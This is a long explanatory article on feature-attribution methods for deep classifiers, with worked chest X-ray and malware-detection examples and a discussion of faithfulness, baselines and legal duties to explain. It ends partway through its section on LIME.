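# Feature attribution for deep classifiers: how it works, what it shows and whether it meets legal duties to explain

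## What is a feature attribution, and who needs one?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method assigns each feature of an input a number meant to indicate how much that feature contributed to the output. A feature is any separate part of the input, such as a pixel of an image, a laboratory value or a byte of a file. Most of the well-known methods date from the 2010s, when deep neural networks had become the standard tool for recognising images and nobody could tell from looking at a network why it had put a given image in a given class. Hospitals and security teams now use such networks, and several laws give people a claim to some explanation of decisions based on them. Researchers and lawyers disagree about how far attributions can provide that explanation.

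### Two decisions

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The software shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network passes it through 121 layers of arithmetic to compute the probability. A further calculation produces a heatmap of the areas that most favoured the diagnosis. The group trained the network on 98,637 X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 others. They had no independent diagnosis to check against, so they measured how well each reader agreed with the other readers' labels. On the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the network reached 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Experts evidently differ a good deal over the same image, and a doctor who disagrees with the network has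 reason to ask what its output was based on.

In computer security, the comparable decision is whether a file is malicious. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) built MalConv, a network that takes in a whole Windows program as a sequence of some two million raw bytes and classifies it as malicious or benign. Older antivirus products match files against hand-written rules called signatures, so an analyst can look up the rule that flagged a file, but MalConv has no such rules. A detector for malicious logins does a similar job with other features, such as the hour, the country and the number of preceding failed password attempts.

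### From input to score

All of these systems are classifiers, models that assign an input to a class such as "pneumonia" or "malicious". A deep classifier does this in many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple further step, such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights (the model's parameters) until the outputs fit the labels of known cases. The last layer produces a number for each class, called the class score, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a class's score raises its probability.

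For some models the weights themselves are an explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from the simplest case, a linear model, whose score for an input with features x₁ to xₙ is

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

In a linear model, each feature has one weight, and a change in that feature has the same effect on the score whatever the other features are. Anyone can read off which features matter. A linear model with a modest number of features is therefore inherently interpretable, meaning that its own computation can serve as the explanation.

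A deep network meets neither condition. No weight belongs to a single pixel, because every pixel feeds into many sums, which feed into many more. The effect of changing one pixel also depends on all the others. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the most accurate medical models as computing through millions of interacting parameters that even their developers cannot fully trace. Publishing the weights would not solve this. A hospital that had them all could, in principle, redo the whole calculation by hand and get the same probability of pneumonia, but no step would correspond to "fluid in the left lower lobe".

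We can still look at how the network behaves near one input. If brightening one pixel of an X-ray by 0.01, with everything else unchanged, raises the score by 0.03, the score is rising at a rate of 3 with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the list of these rates, one per feature, as the change shrinks towards zero. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient as the weights of a linear model that approximates the network near one image. The approximation holds only near that image, and a different X-ray has a different gradient.

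### What counts as an attribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate three terms that people in the field use loosely. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict or check a model's behaviour from its structure. Explanation is a broad category that includes attribution, similar past cases, rules and counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Attribution is the narrow task of dividing one prediction among the features, so for a model f and an input x with d features, an attribution is a list of d numbers. Feature attribution also differs from data attribution, which looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025).

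For an image, a program can draw the attribution scores as a coloured overlay, called a saliency map or heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the term "saliency map" for a map of the gradient's size at each pixel, and textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still use it that way. More broadly, the term is used for any attribution drawn over an image.

Attributions are local explanations, because each concerns one output for one input rather than the model's general behaviour. They are usually also post-hoc, which means that they are computed after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find some irony in explaining one complex algorithm with another. The attribution may also misrepresent the classifier, which may itself be wrong about the patient.

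*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recommends using "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other, and the difference matters most when a classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition of interest. For example, a classifier can learn to rely on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. In security, researchers often take their harmless files from a clean installation of Windows, and Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such a collection learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", which did not help them classify files from elsewhere. A faithful attribution for such a model would point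 to traces of Microsoft's authorship, which an analyst would find absurd. The analyst would find an attribution that pointed to something suspicious-looking more convincing, but it would be false.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that because this belief has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also doubt that any explanation of a deep network will be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to measure how faithful each explanation is. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, which can disagree.

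### Records and reasons

Suppose a detector quarantines a program on a company's payroll server, and the next day nobody gets paid. An investigator with good logs can establish which file the detector examined, which version of the model ran, what score it produced and what threshold triggered the quarantine. This is traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records which input, model version and steps led to an output. An investigator who wants to know why that file scored 0.97 when a nearly identical one scored 0.10 needs an explanation, because even complete logs may not show this.

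Laws such as the European Union's AI Act contain both duties to ensure traceability and duties to explain, and meeting one does not meet the other. But explanation depends on traceability. If the company has updated its detector since the incident and kept no copy of the old one, an attribution computed today explains the output of a different model. Traceability is also the easier of the two to achieve, since it mostly requires storage and discipline.

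### Four people who want an explanation

A developer wants to find faults in the model. If attributions repeatedly highlight the corner of the X-ray, the training data may contain a shortcut, and the developer can check by covering the corner and testing again. A misleading attribution wastes some of the developer's time but does little other harm. Developers have also been the main users of attributions. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that organisations used local explanations mostly to let their own engineers and data scientists audit models before release, and seldom shared them with end users.

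A clinician or security analyst must decide whether to believe the output in a particular case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim as appropriate trust, meaning that users accept the output when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), such users may also need the explanation to justify what they do next. Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and supplies a heatmap. When the patient asks why the score is so high, the radiologist can point to the nodule, as she could have without the heatmap, but she cannot say what in the nodule drove the score.

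Human experts cannot always give the right reason for a correct decision either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested twelve analysts at a European security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks) on six cases from their own workplace. The analysts judged correctly whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The study is small and covers one centre, but it gives reason not to treat a correct verdict as evidence of a correct reason, in people or in software.

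An auditor or a court later checks whether the system worked as its makers and users claimed. That check requires documentation that withstands hostile examination, including explanations that someone else can reproduce. Martens and colleagues note that such formal documentation can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. They also point out that some methods give different results on the same model and data when only the random seed changes, which is a problem for a court even if a developer can ignore it.

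The person affected by a decision may be a patient, an employee locked out of an account, or a small software firm whose program a detector has flagged. They want to know whether they have grounds to contest the decision, and what to contest. Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions such a person might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". An attribution addresses only the first, and its form may be little help. For example, it may rank a hundred features when the applicant could have used the counterfactual that another $200 of income would have changed the outcome. *Information That Matters* (2024) finds that current explanations rarely meet the needs of affected people.

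These four do not exactly match legal categories. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) compares a similar list from the research literature with the AI Act's roles and finds that they broadly match. The Act's two main roles are the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. A hospital is a deployer, and it will often depend on the provider for any explanation it gives patients.

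### Why errors make the question pressing

People need explanations mainly because these classifiers can be wrong. In 2023, VTM's *Lidský radiolog je v diagnostikování plicních chorob stále lepší než umělá inteligence* reported on a Danish study that tested four commercial tools on 2,040 chest X-rays. The tools found between 72% and 91% of cases of airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, and raised more false alarms than radiologists did. Newer tools may well do better, and there are many more of them. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices with AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told the newspaper that even a tool that beats experts on average will make some mistakes that no human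 would. Radiologists using such a tool have to find the rare wrong output among many right ones.

Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) describes a project in 41 hospitals in Hungary, Czechia, Poland and Romania, where software analysed 494,688 chest X-rays for signs of cancer. Radiologists checked the flagged images and judged that 4,288 cases warranted further investigation. When the researchers added up the results, these cases had led to 209 confirmed lung cancers, and 245 suspicious findings were still open. So about one investigation in twenty had found a cancer by then, even though radiologists had already screened the software's suggestions. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 209 cancers would have been found without the software.

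In security the imbalance is far greater. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) tested a recent raw-byte detector on 30,233 files. It missed 245 of 17,211 malicious files and raised false alarms on 253 of 13,022 harmless ones, so more than 98% of its alarms were correct. But over half the files in that test were malicious. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, the same detector, run on a million files at the same error rates, would catch about 99 of the 100 malicious files and raise about 19,400 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) identify this base-rate problem as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts with too many alarms start to skim or suppress them.

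Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied alerts at one American research centre, where network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% related to successful attacks. Almost half were correctly triggered by something with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the centre had reasons to keep. Four of the eleven successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. An attribution might help an analyst dismiss harmless alerts faster, but it can't help with an attack that raises no alert, because there is no output to explain.

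### A running example

The calculations in later sections use an alarm small enough to work out by hand. It watches logins for two warning signs. Let x₁ be 1 if the login comes from a country where the user has never been and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be 1 if a long run of failed passwords came just before and 0 if none did. Values in between stand for weaker signs. The alarm's score is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

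the sum of the two signs, capped at 1. With neither sign present the score is 0. Either sign alone brings it to 1, and so do both together. In the case to explain, both are present: x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the score is 1.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a small neural network of this form to show a weakness in earlier attribution methods. A single hidden unit computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output is 1 − h. The output saturates, meaning that once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, increasing either input does not change it. Large classifiers can saturate in the same way, for example when either of two patches of an X-ray would be enough on its own for a high pneumonia score.

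Attributing the score usually requires a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Here the natural choice is x₁ = x₂ = 0, an ordinary login, for which the score is 0. Many methods also aim for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Here that difference is 1. Either sign alone would have produced the same score, so it is far from obvious what share of that 1 the unfamiliar country should get.

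## How do gradient-based methods compute an attribution?

Most attribution methods for deep networks start from the gradient, partly because software to compute it already exists. Training a network requires the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to find these rates, starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by the local rate of change at each step. To compute an attribution, a program keeps the weights fixed and carries the same calculation back to the input. One backward pass gives a rate for every feature, so explaining a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, takes little longer than classifying it.

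### The plain gradient

For an input x and a class score S, the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues gives feature i the value

|∂S/∂xᵢ|,

the size of the gradient regardless of its sign. For a colour image they took the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. The map answers the question of which pixels would change the score most if each changed by the same tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, had learned from marked object positions. Gradients therefore contain some information about where an object is, although the group also needed a colour-segmentation step to spread the highlighted pixels over the whole object.

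A gradient is a rate of change, however, which differs from an input's contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an example in which capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so someone deciding what to change should put the next dollar into the second. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, so explaining where the money came from requires the contributions.

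The gap is wider in the alarm example. When both warning signs are present, the score, min(1, x₁ + x₂), is saturated, so the gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both the unfamiliar country and the failed passwords. These zeros are correct because a tiny change in either input would leave the score at 1, but an analyst who read them as contributions would wrongly conclude that neither sign contributed to the alarm.

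### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

The simplest way to turn a rate into a contribution is to multiply it by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

For the investments, this gives the correct values, $105,000 and $10,000. For a network, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the input to zero. In the alarm, the slope changes, and the method again gives 1 × 0 = 0 for both signs.

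Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the input also prevents a feature whose value is 0 from receiving any credit. If 0 encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly. This could matter on an X-ray, where air appears dark and a dark area may be the finding. Multiplied maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image, since an edge in the image can reappear in the map even where the gradient has none.

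Smilkov and colleagues were mainly concerned with another fault. Gradient maps of photographs look noisy, with bright pixels scattered apparently at random. The network may really depend on those pixels, but the group suspected that the gradient simply fluctuates over very short distances. They moved one image a small step, too small for a person to see and too small to change the predicted class, and plotted the gradient for a single pixel along the way. It swung sharply. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise added:

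(1/n) × Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x.

SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the score is on average in the neighbourhood of the input. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference.

The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. The group inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient, with highlights on the object rather than the background. This shows that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. Sarpong and Commey show that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, in which each output is an average over noisy inputs. Some versions of SmoothGrad average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any blurred model. Averaging also does not fix saturation. With 20% noise, hardly any noisy copy of the login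 falls below the point where the alarm's score starts to drop, so each sign receives an attribution of about 0.0002.

### Guided backpropagation

Another way to clean up a map is to change the backward pass. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative values into zero. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a rate back only if its own input was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, in which the ReLU also blocks any negative rate from the layer above. This removes signals from units that lower the score, and the resulting maps are very sharp.

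The paper itself notes that the result is not a true gradient, and it is hard to state a question that it answers. A programmer can build the alarm in two ways, as

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) or as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

For any given login, both networks compute the same score, but the attribution depends on how the programmer wrote the formula. In the first network, the rate arriving at the only ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks it and both signs get 0, whatever the login. In the second, it blocks the rate at the subtracted unit and lets the rate at the other through, so at (1, 1) each sign gets 1.

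Guided backpropagation has trouble telling classes apart on real images. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for either animal. The method also does badly in tests, described in a later section, that replace a network's weights with random numbers.

### Dividing up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts with the score and divides it up. The output unit begins with relevance equal to the whole score. Each unit k then distributes its relevance Rₖ among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each supplied. If unit i had activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ, it receives

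Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where the sum runs over all the units h that feed into k. A unit with relevance 6 whose two inputs supplied 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. An input that pulled against the total receives relevance of the opposite sign. The process ends at the pixels, and the total stays the same at every layer. Bach and colleagues call this conservation. The question is how to share out the score according to what each part of the network put in.

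Conservation alone does not determine the attribution. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy. They give the example of a rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each input's contribution. This rule conserves the total, but for an image classified as a cat, it counts every pixel in favour of "cat", including pixels that lowered the score. Practical versions of LRP also need to handle sums close to zero, which make the fractions very large. The common ε-rule does this by adding a small number ε to the denominator.

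Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so it fails on the alarm too. In the network 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), the hidden unit is off when both signs are present, and the whole score comes from the constant 1. The ε-rule therefore assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the two signs. The relevances still add up to the score, but only because they include a constant that an analyst cannot investigate.

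DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed alongside their saturation example, propagates differences from a baseline instead. For the baseline, an ordinary login (0, 0), the alarm's hidden unit receives 1 and outputs 1. For the suspicious login, it receives −1 and outputs 0. Its input has fallen by 2 and its output by 1, which gives an average slope of 0.5. DeepLIFT uses this slope where backpropagation would use the slope at the end point, which is 0, so each sign receives 0.5. Comparing with a baseline thus solves the saturation problem in a single backward pass.

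### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved it with true gradients. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Each feature's attribution is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the change in score between the two.

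For the alarm with baseline (0, 0), the point at stage α is (α, α) and the score there is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each sign is 1 until the score stops rising at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the sign's change from the baseline, which is 1, gives each sign an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the full difference between the scores at the baseline and the input.

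The baseline could instead be (1, 0), a login from an unfamiliar country with no failed passwords. This might be a reasonable comparison for an employee who travels constantly. The score is 1 along the whole line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives 0 to both signs. This result is correct because the score was already 1 at the baseline, which leaves no difference to divide. The model and the login are the same as before, but the attributions differ because the login is now compared with this traveller's usual login instead of an ordinary one at (0, 0).

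In other models, changing the baseline shifts credit between inputs instead of removing it. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂, which would describe an alarm that goes off only if both signs are present. With a baseline of (0, 0), each sign gets 0.5, while with a baseline of (1, 0), the country gets 0 and the failed passwords get 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal. For photographs they use a black image, though they acknowledge that random noise would also qualify. A black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball, because a pixel that is black in both images doesn't change between them and so receives no attribution. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including a blurred copy of the image, the average of the training data, and an average over many baselines drawn from the data. In a table of laboratory values,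 zero is a poor choice because no living patient has a potassium level of zero. An average patient and a healthy patient are both sensible baselines, but they can yield different attributions for the same prediction, so a heatmap is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

The straight line from a black image to an X-ray passes through many dim X-rays of a kind that the network never saw in training, and training did not constrain the network's gradients there. Some variants follow a different path, for instance from a blurred image to a sharp one, and divide the same total differently.

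In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference in score. When they applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions fell on what appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The group traced this to a flaw in the network's design. This is a good example of how attributions can help a developer, partly because the developer could then inspect the network and confirm the fault.

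### The axioms and what they exclude

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that experiments cannot easily distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model, so they specified properties that any method should have.

Completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the difference in score, rules out the plain gradient, gradient times input (except for linear models) and SmoothGrad. It does not determine how to divide the total, so the alarm's attributions could be 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. Nor does it ensure that removing a feature lowers the score by that feature's attribution. Failed passwords receive 0.5, but without them the alarm's score would still be 1. Because each feature gets only one number, attributions cannot record how features combine. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for all the methods they compared, attributions match the effect of removing every possible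 group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

Sensitivity has two parts. The first requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Suppose the password sign stays at 0.5 while the country sign goes from 0 to 1. The alarm's score rises from 0.5 to 1, but the gradient at the end point is 0, so the plain gradient breaks this rule. Guided backpropagation breaks it too. The second part requires that a feature that never affects the output receives zero, which excludes any method that spreads credit evenly over the image. According to Sarpong and Commey, some LRP rules fail this second requirement.

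Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. Otherwise an attribution might reflect how an engineer wrote the network, or which of several equivalent sets of weights the training happened to reach. Guided backpropagation has already failed this test on the alarm. Sundararajan and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and LRP with another pair of equivalent networks:

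- network A: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- network B: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both output 1. Working through the rules by hand gives these attributions for x₁ and x₂:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, constants receive no relevance | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
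| LRP, constants receive their share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Sources disagree on whether DeepLIFT and LRP are implementation-invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding that neither is, while Sarpong and Commey's survey lists both as invariant under their standard rules. The calculation suggests that LRP's invariance depends largely on how constants are treated. If the constant −1 receives its share of the relevance, the two networks give the same attributions, but the attributions to the inputs then add up to 2 instead of 1. The counterexample holds for DeepLIFT, so the survey's entry for that method appears to be wrong.

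Integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms, but so do other methods. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) could add the unfamiliar country first and then the failed passwords, which would give the country 1 and the passwords 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging over all orders of adding the features also treats them alike, and leads to the Shapley values of the next section. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* derives integrated gradients from several other sets of axioms. These results give a developer good reasons to prefer integrated gradients to related methods, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

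Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients mostly agreed closely, except in networks that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness. In a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly, all the methods gave the same attributions. In Inception V3, a large image network, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

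### Grad-CAM

All of the methods so far assign a number to each pixel, and people find the resulting speckle hard to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed, works with larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each layer scans its input for local patterns and records where it finds them in grids of numbers called feature maps. The last convolutional layer has the most abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserves their rough position. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map k and averages it over the map's cells to get a single weight αₖ. It then adds up the maps Aₖ with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

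heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The question it answers is roughly which regions contain patterns that favour this class.

Take a network with only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Suppose that the score rises with the four cells of the first map at rates of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average to a weight of 1, and falls with every cell of the second at a rate of 1, for a weight of −1. The heatmap then comes out as follows:

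| Cell | First map (weight 1) | Second map (weight −1) | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Only the top-left cell lights up. The other three look identical, although there was no evidence at the bottom left, conflicting evidence at the top right, and clear evidence against the class at the bottom right. If the class were pneumonia, a radiologist could not tell from the heatmap that part of the lung had counted against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because without this step the maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the right one less accurately. This is sensible for finding objects, but it is a serious drawback when explaining a close decision.

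The example also shows how coarse the method is. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 2-by-2 map covers 112 by 112 pixels. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges and smooths the grid, which makes the heatmap look more precise than the calculation is. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to restore detail by multiplying the heatmap by a guided-backpropagation picture, but the fine detail then comes from guided backpropagation, which has the faults described above.

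Averaging the gradient can also lose information. If the score rises with the top half of a feature map and falls equally with the bottom half, the map's weight is 0 and it contributes nothing to the heatmap. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding the maps together. According to Sarpong and Commey, this makes the heatmap more faithful but less smooth.

Grad-CAM's strength is that it distinguishes between classes. In an image of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat when explaining the score for "cat" and the dog when explaining the score for "dog". In an object-location test using the network VGG-16, its error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM generalises an older technique, class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only for networks with a particular final layer. Grad-CAM doesn't change the network, whereas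 adapting VGG-16 to CAM required retraining it and raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

### Vision transformers and current practice

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each pair of tokens, the network computes a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients work on vision transformers without changes because these networks are also differentiable.

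Grad-CAM needs feature maps, which a transformer does not naturally have. A programmer might arrange the tokens in a grid and treat them as maps, or use the attention weights, and must then choose a layer. Two hospitals could therefore compute different heatmaps from the same transformer and both report them as Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audited 175 papers and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method. Many cited only the original paper, which covers convolutional networks. The audit recommends that reviewers treat "Grad-CAM on a ViT" as underspecified unless the adaptation is fully described.

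Attention rollout is a common way to use a transformer's attention weights as an explanation. It combines the attention of all the layers by multiplying their weight tables together, with an allowance for connections that skip a layer. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class, and that rollout ignores the non-linear steps between layers. Rollout also gives the same map for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) addresses these problems by extending relevance propagation to transformers, with rules that preserve total relevance through the attention layers and produce a separate map for each class. This method outperformed attention-based maps on image and text classifiers, but it requires detailed tracking of relevance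 through every component of the network.

The old methods remain in use alongside these. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods for vision transformers, including gradient, CAM and attention methods, and warns that newer transformer designs violate the structural assumptions these methods rely on. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, count the plain gradient and integrated gradients among the most popular methods for image classifiers but find their maps noisy and unstable. They trace much of the instability to the classifier. Where its score curves sharply, the gradient changes quickly from one input to the next, and no attribution formula can fully hide this.

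They therefore used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. This concentrated the maps on fewer pixels but also made them more likely to change when the output barely did, a problem that an added smoothing layer reduced. Participants in a 65-person study rated the smoothed maps as more trustworthy. But accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on one standard set of small photographs and from 96.3% to 66.6% on another.

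Every method in this family also needs access to the network's internals. A hospital that receives only a score from its supplier's software cannot compute a gradient, though it may be able to alter the input and see how the score changes.

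## How do methods that remove or replace features work?

Methods that alter the input need only the model's output, so they work on a deep network, a collection of decision trees or a supplier's web service. They differ in which features they hide, what they replace them with, and how they turn the resulting scores into attributions.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion hides one feature at a time. The attribution of feature i is the drop in score when a neutral value takes its place:

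f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

For an image, a program covers one patch at a time with a plain square. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16, takes 196 runs of the network, plus one for the untouched image. The colour of the square matters because a black square on a chest X-ray can itself look like a finding.

In the alarm example, hiding either the unfamiliar country or the failed passwords leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each sign a value of 0. Each value correctly measures how much the score falls when that sign alone is hidden. But hiding both signs lowers the score to 0, and single-feature occlusion doesn't test this. It will miss the evidence whenever a classifier has two sufficient reasons for its output, such as pneumonia in both lungs.

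RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many features at once. It generates thousands of random masks, runs the model on each masked image, and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which that pixel was visible. RISE gives 1 to both of the alarm's signs, the country and the passwords, because the score is 1 whenever either is visible. If each sign is visible half the time, a third sign that the alarm ignored would get 0.75, the average over all masks, so a RISE value is meaningful only relative to the others.

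### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For an image, the program divides the pixels into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many copies of the image, replacing some patches in each with the average colour of their surroundings. After running the classifier on every copy, it fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches were left intact, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The fitted weights of this linear model are the attributions.

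Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the fit as choosing the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple, for example by limiting how many patches it uses.

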